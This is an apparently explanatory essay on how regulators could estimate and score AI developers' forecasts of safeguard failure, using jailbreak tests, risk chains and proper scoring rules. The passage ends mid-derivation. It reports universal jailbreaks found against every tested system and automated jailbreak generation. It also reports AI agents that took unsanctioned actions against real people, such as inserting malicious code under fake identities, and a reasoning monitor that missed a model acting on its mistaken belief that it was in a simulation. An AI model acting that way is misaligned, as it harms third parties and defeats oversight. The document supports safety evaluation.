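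Bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, reveal ways to get past a safeguard but not how likely it is to fail. A single report may describe a trick that one person knows or one that thousands already use. If no reports arrive, the safeguard may be strong or the reward too small. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that also buys attack methods on black markets whenever the price falls below what an amateur attacker might pay. The price is some evidence of how hard the safeguard is to beat.

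### What outside testers have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts try to defeat the safeguards of leading models. They look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a safeguard across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. The time the experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from minutes in the first system to several hours in the second, about 40 times as long. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

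A safeguard's failure probability depends on how long attackers keep trying, so a safeguard that takes 40 times as long to beat is not necessarily 40 times less likely to fail. Suppose half of all attackers would give up after an hour, another 40% after a full working day, and the last 10% after a month. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to beat stops none of them. One that takes 40 times as long, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, stops only the half who give up after an hour, so the failure probability falls from 1 to 0.5.

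An amateur would usually need far longer than AISI's experts to get past safeguards. AISI also points out that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Safeguards vary greatly between developers and types of request, so a result for one company's biological safeguards can't be applied to another company's, or to the same company's cyber safeguards.

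Universal jailbreaks pose a further problem for the chain because one expert can find a method that everyone else can use. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works nine times in ten, and a fifth of the attackers use it. They succeed 36 times and the others 8 times, so 44 of the 200 attempts get past the first safeguard instead of 10. Its failure probability rises from 5% to 22%, although the safeguard itself has not changed. Even an excellent test may therefore produce a figure that is wrong two months later.

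Attackers may not need the expert either. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October it reported on a different safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download. The filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training that a user can do. Testing only the unmodified model would have missed this weakness.

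### Rates measured with safeguards off

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a test in which AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents open internet access. It deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, so the results don't measure how well safeguards work. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, including an attempt to use fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project. It found no resulting harm.

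Ten in 122 is 8%, which estimates the chance that an agent tries something harmful during a task of this kind. In a developer's risk model, that step comes before the safeguard acts. Entering 8% as the safeguard's failure probability would be a mistake, because the safeguard had no opportunity to fail in this test. The test results are equally consistent with harmful action getting through in about 0.08% of runs, if the classifiers would have stopped 99% of the attempts, and in 8%, if they would have stopped none.

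The 8% has limits even as a measure of that earlier link. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs (21% of its 43 runs), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other (3% of its 35). The five other models had no such cases in 44 runs, so the average doesn't match the rate of any single model. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve it. Finally, these are cases of agents exceeding their instructions, so they aren't direct evidence about the 200 people in the running example who set out to misuse a model.

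No system was monitoring AISI's test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour, which may have gone unnoticed.

Replaying a known incident with the safeguards on can show whether they would have stopped it. Anthropic did this with the first three of its own incidents, which had also happened without the usual cyber safeguards. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. A separate filter for autonomous actions would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward caught two and missed the one involving Mythos 5.

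This is the right kind of test, but it has only three cases. A classifier that misses a third of such incidents would still catch all three about 30% of the time. Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, which can supply any number of cases. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These are again rates before any safeguard acts. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world because the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

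### Safeguards that fail together

The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning. Mythos 5 had concluded, despite a good deal of evidence to the contrary, that it was operating in a simulation, so it did not restrain itself.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers generally combine several layers of safeguards. If two layers each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But a single cause can defeat several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that also defeats the other layer. Shared causes then defeat both layers in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. The remaining failures, about 4.5% for each layer, coincide by chance in about 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.2% of cases. The total is about 0.7%,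 nearly three times the figure for independent failures.

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| One tenth | 0.70% |
| One half | 2.6% |
| All | 5% |

Improving each layer separately has limited value when both can fail from the same cause. If the developer eliminated every independent failure in both layers but left the common cause, both would still fail together 0.5% of the time. This is twice the rate calculated for the original layers by assuming their failures are independent.

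Suppose the developer in the running example measured the second safeguard's failure rate of 0.10 on all 200 attempts a year, rather than only on the ten that get past the first. If a tenth of the first safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the second, the correct rate for those ten is about 0.19. The headline estimate then rises from 0.002 to about 0.0037 a year, even though both measurements were accurate.

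No one has published how often a frontier model's safeguards fail together, so the one tenth is only an illustration. One reason to expect some overlap is that two safeguards may both be language models that read the same text, so a trick that fools one may fool the other. Routine patching can add to the overlap. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer trains both the model and its filters on the jailbreaks it has discovered, so neither is specially prepared for a jailbreak that nobody has reported. Safeguards that work differently should overlap less. For example, a rule that customers must prove their identity doesn't depend on how cleverly they phrase a request.

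A developer could measure the dependence between safeguards directly by testing them on the same attempts. It could keep every red-team request that beats the first safeguard and run it against the second. This would give far more than ten cases a year, all meeting the condition of the second link, though they would come from testers rather than real attackers.

### From test results to a risk figure

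Clymer and colleagues go furthest in connecting a safeguard test to an estimate of risk. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. The attackers they consider are amateurs with less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

The hypothetical developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Each member of a red team tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many they have obtained after a given number of hours. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The red team should be more skilled than the attackers, be well paid for successes, and own no shares in the company. Constant bans would interrupt the work, so the developer tells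 the testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks that make it hard to open a new account.

The risk model then asks how many attackers would put up with the delay. In simplified notation, the expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. A safeguard lowers the risk by stretching p(t), because an attacker now needs the original working time plus the time spent evading the safeguard to reach the same chance of success. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and subtracts the value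 of R for a world without the model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

The result depends on how long attackers would persist, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add 40 days. People who obtain all 100 answers succeed 2% of the time, and everyone else fails. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60 days, 200 attempts a year lead to 1.2 successes without the safeguards and 0.2 with them. The safeguards therefore stop five-sixths of the successes, a failure probability of 0.17. But if 15% of attackers would persist for 60 days, the same red-team results imply 0.6 successes a year with the safeguards and a failure probability of 0.5.

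The failure probability also depends on the attackers' patience, so even a perfect measurement of the evasion time leaves it uncertain by a factor of three here. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate that patience. They describe their work as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be replaced by cautious ones. However, a model so cautious that it always predicts danger is of little use for deciding when developers should act.

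One assumption is that attempts are independent. A published universal jailbreak would violate this assumption, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves enough time for a developer that has committed to reacting within one month. The delay exists because these attackers need weeks or months to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues do not solve the problem for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

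They count the layers as added time in their calculation, which avoids multiplying two failure probabilities, but the layers may still be dependent. An attacker who is good at evading a filter may also be good at evading a ban, and two separate red teams would not reveal this. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize attempts to quantify safety cases, which often combine claims as if they were independent.

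The other published method is to ask experts how much safeguards change the final risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a separate scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% with two sets of precautions in place.

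The added risk in the influenza scenario therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, about a tenth of its original size. (This is rough, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median expert's own difference.) A developer can't use that tenth as the failure probability of its safeguards, because it reflects both the developers' precautions (protections against jailbreaks and a requirement to keep the models' weights private) and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. If the two worked independently, the developers' precautions could have a failure probability of 0.2 and the screening 0.5, or the reverse, and the combined failure probability would still be 0.1.

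These are also judgements rather than measurements. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the institute's test with the research group SecureBio. Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that superforecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. Both comparisons concern what AI can do for people in a laboratory, and nobody has yet checked the experts' estimates of how much the precautions would help.

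## Scoring the parts that can be observed

Once outside reviewers have counted the attempts and failures, the regulator needs a formula that scores the forecasts against the counts. It has to be a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, and some formulas that look reasonable don't do this.

### Scores for yes-or-no events and for counts

Let p be the reported probability of an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two of the most common scoring rules are

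Brier penalty = (p − x)²

log penalty = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Both are penalties, so lower is better. The log penalty uses natural logarithms and is measured in nats. Suppose the developer reports a probability of 0.05 that an attempt gets through the first safeguard. If an attempt gets through, the Brier penalty is 0.90 and the log penalty is 3.00 nats. If the safeguard stops it, the Brier penalty is 0.0025 and the log penalty is 0.05 nats.

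To see why the Brier rule is proper, suppose the developer believes the probability is q but reports p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 but reports 0.65, which raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

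The expected log penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative below q, zero at q and positive above it, so forecasters again minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, q.

Predd and colleagues contrast the Brier rule with one that uses the plain distance |p − x|, where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, its expected penalty is q + (1 − 2q)p, which increases with p whenever q is below one half. A developer that believed its safeguard failed 5% of the time would do best to report 0%, cutting its expected penalty from 0.095 to 0.05. A regulator that graded safeguard forecasts by their average absolute error would therefore reward developers for reporting that their safeguards never fail.

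Experts made this kind of mistake in an international programme for testing earthquake forecasts, which used a "parimutuel gambling score" that treats forecasts as bets against each other. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that this score is generally improper and that the direction of its bias depends on which forecasts take part. A regulator that scored developers' forecasts as bets against each other could have the same problem.

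The number of attempts needs a different rule because it can be any whole number. The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate. If the developer forecasts λ attempts a year, the probability of exactly k is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, and the log penalty is

λ − k ln λ + ln k!

If the developer believes the average is μ and reports λ, its expected penalty is λ − μ ln λ plus a term that doesn't depend on λ. The slope is 1 − μ/λ, which is zero at λ = μ.

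This calculation uses only the average, so a developer still does best to report the average it believes, even if the Poisson distribution is wrong. But the size of the penalty can be misleading. Serafini and colleagues note that many tests of earthquake forecasts rely on the Poisson assumption although researchers have found it unrealistic. Misuse attempts may also come in bursts, for example after someone publishes a jailbreak. With a forecast of 200, the penalty is about 12 nats for a year with 260 attempts, against 3.6 for a year with exactly 200. A developer that expects bursts should be allowed to submit a probability for every possible count. Its penalty would then be the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual count.

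### Scoring a link only when its condition holds

Developers still have an incentive to be honest when the second safeguard is scored only on attempts that reach it. The expected penalty for a link is the probability that its condition holds, times the expected penalty when it does. As long as the forecast can't change that probability, the developer can reduce only the expected penalty when the condition holds, which is lowest when it reports its honest conditional probability.

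The log rule has a further advantage for chains. According to the developer's figures, the chance that an attempt gets past the first safeguard and is then stopped by the second is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The log penalty for this path is

−ln 0.045 = −ln 0.05 − ln 0.90 = 3.00 + 0.11 = 3.10 nats (after rounding)

The log score of a whole chain is the sum of the log scores of the links that the attempt tested, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The regulator can therefore use the link scores to see where a bad total came from. Under the Brier rule, the link scores don't add up to the score of the chain.

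The same addition gives the expected loss from misreporting, meaning the extra penalty compared with an honest report. For one case, the loss under the log rule is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief q and the report p. Over n cases,

expected loss = n × D(q, p)

Under the Brier rule, (p − q)² replaces D(q, p). If the link comes late in the chain, n is the expected number of cases.

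For example, a developer that believes 0.05 for the first safeguard but reports 0.025 loses, on average, about 0.01 nats per case, or 2.0 nats over 200 cases. In a single year, however, the lower figure gets the better score if seven or fewer attempts get through, which happens in about 21% of years even if 0.05 is exactly right. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two scores, so that the judge can decline to prefer either forecast when there is too little data.

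### Very small probabilities

The two rules differ most for probabilities near zero, such as the developer's figure of 0.002 for the final link. Suppose the developer believes that figure. Reporting 0.0001 instead would lower the headline estimate to the regulator's limit.

| Report, for a belief of 0.002 | Expected loss per case, Brier | Expected loss per case, log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
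| 0.005 | 0.000009 | 0.0012 nats |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000036 | 0.0041 nats |
| 0 | 0.000004 | unlimited |

The columns are in different units, so each penalty is easier to judge against another misreport scored by the same rule. Reporting 0.04 for a belief of 0.05 adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty, 28 times as much as the twenty-fold understatement in the table. Under the log rule, it adds 0.0012 nats, less than a third as much as the understatement.

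The Brier loss depends on the absolute difference between the probability a developer believes and the one it reports, while the log loss near zero depends mostly on their ratio. As a result, if the true probability of the catastrophe is below 0.0025, a developer that calls it impossible has a better expected Brier score than one that says 0.005. Serafini and colleagues show that for any event less likely than not, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast of more than twice the true probability. They suggest that the log rule may be better for forecasts that trigger alarms, because overconfidence could lead to deaths.

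Under the log rule, the penalty is infinite if an event happens after the developer gave it a probability of zero, and no company can pay an infinite fine. Capping the penalty would make the rule improper. With a cap of 5 nats, a developer that believes the probability is 0.002 has an expected penalty of 0.012 if it reports honestly and 0.010 if it reports zero. A better solution is to set a minimum for the reported probability. With a minimum of one in a million, the largest penalty for an event that happens is 13.8 nats, and honesty is still optimal for any belief above the minimum.

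### Two years of the running example

A total penalty means little by itself, because even a perfect forecaster gets a higher penalty for uncertain events than for predictable ones. The regulator can compare the developer's penalty with that of a reference forecast for the same cases. If the regulator fixes the reference forecast in advance, subtracting that forecast's penalty from the developer's doesn't change the developer's incentives.

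Suppose 210 people try to misuse the model in the first year. Of these, 14 get past the first safeguard, and 2 of those get past the second. No catastrophe follows within the three years that the final link allows.

| Quantity | Developer's forecast | Reference forecast | What happened | Developer's penalty (nats) | Reference penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 200 | 250 | 210 | 3.84 | 6.98 |
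| First safeguard fails | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14 of 210 | 51.99 | 52.89 |
| Second safeguard fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 14 | 5.87 | 5.90 |
| Catastrophe follows | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 of 2 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Total | | | | 61.7 | 65.8 |

The developer's figures score 4.1 nats better than the reference figures. Each total is minus the logarithm of a probability, so the developer's figures made the year's events about 60 times as likely as the reference figures did (e^4.1 ≈ 60). Most of the difference comes from the attempt count. The first safeguard adds 0.9 nats, and the other two links together add less than 0.05.

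In the second year there are 190 attempts, of which 8 get past the first safeguard and none past the second. The developer's penalties are 3.80 nats for the count, 33.30 for the first safeguard and 0.84 for the second, or 37.9 in total, compared with 50.8 for the reference. The final link is void because no attempt reached it. The developer would have had the same score if it had given that link a probability of 0.0001 or 0.9 instead of 0.002. If its figures are right, about 37% of years will end without a test of that link.

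### How much each link should count

The totals above give every case the same weight, so the first safeguard counts far more than the second. A regulator might prefer to weight each link equally by averaging the penalties within it. In the first year, the developer's average lead over the reference would then be 0.004 nats for the first safeguard, 0.002 for the second and 0.008 for the final link. The final link's two cases, in which nothing happened, would contribute more than the 224 tests of the safeguards.

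Weighting links by their influence on the headline estimate makes little difference in a single chain. The estimate is a product, so a 10% error in any factor changes it by 10%, and all the links are equally influential in this sense. Weighting is more useful when a model has several paths, because a link through which 80% of the estimated risk passes deserves more attention than one that carries 2%.

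These shares must come from a reference model. If a developer's own figures set the weights, it could reduce the weight of an embarrassing link by reporting a low risk for its path. With weights that the developer can't affect, honest reporting remains optimal, even if the regulator uses a different proper scoring rule for each link. But a large weight on the final link only makes its rare tests count for more, and doesn't make them more frequent.

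Weighting each link's score by its number of cases is the best default, since the total then measures how well the whole model predicted the year's record. The regulator should also publish the score for each link, because a good score on a link with 200 cases can hide a bad score on a link with ten.

### Events still open at the deadline

Outcomes other than catastrophes can also arrive after the year ends. For example, a safeguard may hold for the whole year and break the following spring. Scoring only the cases that have already ended is improper.

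*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated products and several forecasters who predict when each product will fail. One forecaster reports the correct probabilities given what she knows. A second has the same information but systematically predicts failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If only those products are scored, the second forecaster beats the first, because products that fail within four months are by definition the ones that fail early.

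The proper method also scores the cases that are still open. The developer submits a full forecast of the waiting time, with density f(t) at each time t and a probability S that the event hasn't happened by the deadline. The log penalty is −ln f(t) if the event happens at time t before the deadline, and −ln S if it hasn't happened by then.

Suppose the developer expects someone to find a universal jailbreak after ten months on average, with the same chance in every month. Its probability that none appears within 12 months is e^(−1.2), or 0.30. If nobody has found one by then, the penalty is 1.2 nats. If someone finds one after five months, the penalty is 2.8 nats. (A density depends on the unit of time, so the regulator should compare these figures only with penalties for other forecasts of the same event.)

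The developer should not submit only an average waiting time. Two forecasts can be identical up to the deadline but have different averages because they differ afterward, and a record that stops at the deadline can't show which is more accurate. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring rule solves this problem for averages. Medians and other percentiles can be scored properly, so "an even chance of lasting nine months" is an acceptable forecast.

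For the final link, the developer could give separate probabilities of a catastrophe within one, two and three years of the dangerous answer. The regulator could then publish a provisional score each year.

The method assumes a fixed deadline. If a developer can retire a safeguard when it expects problems, the cases that drop out are no longer typical. Taggart and colleagues don't cover this situation. A regulator could require the developer to keep a copy of the old safeguard running in a test environment until the original deadline.

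### What a score pays and how risk changes the report

To give a score consequences, the regulator could pay the developer a fixed sum minus, say, $10,000 for each nat. The rule remains proper at any such rate, but a low rate may be too weak an incentive. At $10,000 per nat, halving the reported failure probability of the first safeguard would cost the developer an expected $20,000, which is trivial compared with the value of getting a frontier model approved.

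Setting a pass mark for the penalty is riskier than putting a price on it, because a pass mark can give the developer a reason to make its safeguard look worse than it is. Suppose the developer believes each attempt has a 0.10 probability of getting through the second safeguard, expects ten attempts, and passes if its penalty is below 5.1 nats. If it reports 0.10, it passes when at most one attempt gets through, which has a probability of 74%. If it reports 0.20, it also passes when two get through, which raises its chance of passing to 93%.

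Even with a steady price, a proper rule guarantees honesty only if the developer cares about the average payment and not the risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. The analyst receives 100 × (1 − (p − x)²), where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will choose it.

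Risk aversion therefore tends to move reports towards one half, which means overstating the failure probability of a safeguard that rarely fails. For example, a developer with exponential utility, the form of risk aversion that Liu and Saona use, might accept 38% of the maximum payment instead of a coin toss for all of it or nothing. Under the same payment formula, if that developer believed the failure probability was 0.05, it would do best to report about 0.10. This bias is cautious, but it still misleads a regulator who wants the true figure.

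If the regulator knows how risk-averse the developer is, it can remove the bias by changing the payments. Liu and Saona's method chooses the amounts so that the developer's satisfaction with the money, rather than the money itself, follows a proper rule. With exponential utility and a proper score h between 0 and 1, one such payment is

−(1/θ) ln(1 − (1 − e^(−θ)) h)

where θ measures the aversion to risk.

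A regulator is unlikely to know θ, so its payment rule would have to work for every degree of risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove that such a rule can reveal at most whether the forecaster thinks an event is more or less likely than one half. All three links in the example have probabilities below one half, so the rule couldn't distinguish a good safeguard from a mediocre one.

Earlier research that Liu and Saona cite avoids this problem by paying in lottery tickets. If there are only two possible results, such as a fixed fine or no fine, even a very cautious developer will just want the best odds of getting the better one. The regulator could let the chance of the fine rise in proportion to the Brier penalty. That may be hard to defend in court, and it is probably unnecessary for a large company, because fines that are small compared with its revenue shouldn't make it very cautious. But an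 employee whose bonus depends on the forecast they write could still be very cautious.

A proper rule can also pay too little to motivate good research. A developer that guesses 0.05 and one that spends millions on red teams may have similar expected scores. Liu and Saona find the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate a yes-or-no question when payments must stay within fixed limits. Under that rule, all reports on the same side of the initial estimate earn the same payment for a given outcome. If the initial estimate is 0.05, reports of 0.01 and 0.04 earn the same, so a developer that has done the research has no reason to report its exact result.

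### When the developer can influence the outcome

The discussion so far assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but a published failure probability might, because attackers can read it too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the report is out, and show that the report with the best expected score is generally not honest.

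Even if a developer's report has only a small influence on the true failure probability, the developer can score better by reporting too low a figure. Suppose the first safeguard's true failure probability is 5% if the developer reports 5%, and each percentage point added to the report attracts enough skilled attackers to raise the true probability by 0.05 points. Under the Brier rule, the developer does best to report 2.5%, when the true probability is about 4.9%. The lower report is less accurate, but it makes failures slightly rarer and therefore easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

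For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different proper rule can make the error as small as desired, but the stakes become so uneven that accuracy near one probability might be worth millions of dollars and accuracy near another only a few cents. For forecasts with three or more possible outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. This is another reason to score each link as a separate yes-or-no event, although this helps only if a report about one link doesn't influence the other links.

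A simpler remedy is to keep the forecasts secret until the year is over, so that they can't influence attackers. But the regulator still has to read and act on them, and if it refuses to approve a model, no one will learn whether the forecasts for its release were right. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who care about the decision itself. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) scores the forecaster on how well the chosen action turns out, and adds an accuracy score too small to change which action the forecaster favours.

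The developer can also act after making its forecast. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for actions that benefit whoever set the rule. The log score for a safeguard is aligned in this sense. If the developer reports a 0.05 probability of failure, it loses 3.00 nats for each failure and 0.05 nats for each attempt the safeguard stops, so it scores better if the safeguard stops more attempts.

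Scoring the attempt count can give a developer bad incentives. If a developer forecasts 200 attempts and sees only 150, its penalty is 10.3 nats, compared with 3.6 if it had seen 200. It could reduce its penalty by doing less to deter attackers or by counting harmless conversations as attempts. One solution is to use the attempt count to calculate the headline estimate and check the developer's forecasting, but not tie any money to the score.

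Scoring a safeguard also gives the developer a reason to overlook failures, because each failure left out of the record improves the developer's score by 3.00 nats. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that ordinary proper rules fail to deter an expert from manipulating the event being forecast, but that a simple class of rules succeeds in a model that includes audits. An audit of a developer's safeguards would have to cover the logs as well as the forecasts.

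## What a coherence requirement rules out and what it allows

A coherence requirement does not stop a developer from reporting honest warning-event rates while overstating its safeguards. If no scored quantity depends on how well a safeguard works, the developer can give that safeguard any failure probability from 0 to 1, and its numbers will still obey the laws of probability. The requirement restricts what the developer can report only where it must state more numbers than the chain needs, so that a scored number limits the values an unscored one can take.

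### Why incoherent forecasts lose

A theorem about scoring rules might lead a regulator to expect more from coherence. Bruno de Finetti proved it for the Brier penalty, Dennis Lindley extended a version of it to many other rules in 1982, and Predd and colleagues proved it in a more general form. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for several events, and a judge scores each one with a continuous proper scoring rule. If the probabilities are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever happens. If they are coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome.

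In the running example, a dangerous answer might get past both safeguards this year, and a catastrophe might follow from it. The catastrophe can't happen without the answer, so it can't be more probable than the answer. Suppose a developer reports 0.2 for the answer and 0.4 for the catastrophe. These figures are far too high for the example, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. A rival who reports 0.3 for both gets a lower Brier penalty in all three possible outcomes.

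| What happens | Penalty for 0.2 and 0.4 | Penalty for 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous answer | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A dangerous answer but no catastrophe | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| A dangerous answer and a catastrophe | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The proof for the Brier penalty is geometric. Plot each forecast as a point, with the probability of the answer on one axis and the probability of the catastrophe on the other. The three outcomes are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. The careless forecast f = (0.2, 0.4) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point of the triangle is g = (0.3, 0.3). For every corner v,

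|v − f|² ≥ |v − g|² + |g − f|²

so g is closer than f to all three corners. The last term is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the smallest gap between the two columns of the table. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence, which obeys the same inequality.

Most of the numbers in a developer's chain are conditional forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2009) extended the theorem to these and showed why the rule has to be continuous. Suppose the regulator adds 0.5 to the Brier penalty whenever a forecast lands on the wrong side of one half. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite is incoherent, but no coherent forecast scores better in both outcomes. A regulator that fines developers in steps could lose the theorem's guarantee.

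The theorem has a more serious limit here because it adds up the penalties for all the events, and an unscored catastrophe adds none. The careless developer's penalty is therefore 0.04 if no dangerous answer gets through and 0.64 if one does, whether the developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.4, 0.1 or zero. Predd and colleagues note that strict dominance fails for a rule that always gives a penalty of zero, which is effectively the rule for an unscored event. Schervish and colleagues add that, under continuous rules like this one, an incoherent forecast either scores worse than a coherent one in every outcome or always has the same score as one. Here, the incoherent report of 0.2 and 0.4 has the same score as the coherent report of 0.2 and 0.1.

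The regulator could still spot the mistake by comparing the two numbers, and send the submission back. But a developer that wants a low headline estimate is unlikely to overstate the probability of catastrophe. It might report 0.2 and 0.001 when it believes 0.2 and 0.1. Both pairs are coherent, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

Coherence checks are still worthwhile, partly because they don't require waiting for outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a language model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, the trader can sell a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most a dollar. The consistency scores correlated with the models' later Brier scores. However, those models had nothing to gain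 from a particular answer. A developer that knows about the check can adjust its numbers until they pass, and consistency is then much weaker evidence of accuracy.

### The interval that coherence leaves open

A submission that contains only an attempt count and three links can't fail a coherence check. Any numbers between 0 and 1 for the links define an event tree whose branches add up to one, and the headline estimate follows by multiplication. Contradictions become possible only when the developer also states a number that the others already imply.

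Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, gives a set of numbers that shows this. Suppose a bookmaker puts the chance of rain at 0.5 and the chance that a match is cancelled if it rains at 0.4. Together these imply a chance of 0.2 for rain and a cancellation, but the bookmaker quotes 0.4 for that too. A customer can then make three bets at the bookmaker's prices:

- sell, for $40, a bet that pays $100 if it rains and the match is cancelled
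- buy, for $40, a bet that pays $100 if the match is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry
- buy, for $20, a bet that pays $40 if it rains

The customer makes $20 in dry weather, in rain with a match, and in rain without one. If the bookmaker had quoted only the first two probabilities, the customer could not have guaranteed a profit.

De Finetti also showed that if a set of stated probabilities is coherent, the coherent values for the probability of a further event form an interval. Any value outside that interval contradicts the stated probabilities. George Boole had posed the problem of finding the interval in 1854. De Finetti presented his solution in lectures in Paris in 1935, according to *Quantum Violation of Bell's Inequality* (2021), but didn't name it the fundamental theorem of probability until 1974.

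Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, treat the theorem as a linear programming problem, which means finding the smallest and largest values of a sum when other sums of the same unknowns are fixed. The procedure is:

1. List the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them will happen, and give each an unknown probability.
2. Require these unknowns to be zero or more and to add up to one.
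3. Write each stated probability as the sum of the unknowns for the outcomes in which that event happens.
4. Find the smallest and largest possible sums for the further event.

Suppose the precursor has probability p, and a catastrophe can't happen without it. There are three possible outcomes: the precursor with a catastrophe (q₁), the precursor without one (q₂), and neither (q₃). The constraints are

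q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1, q₁ + q₂ = p, and no q below zero

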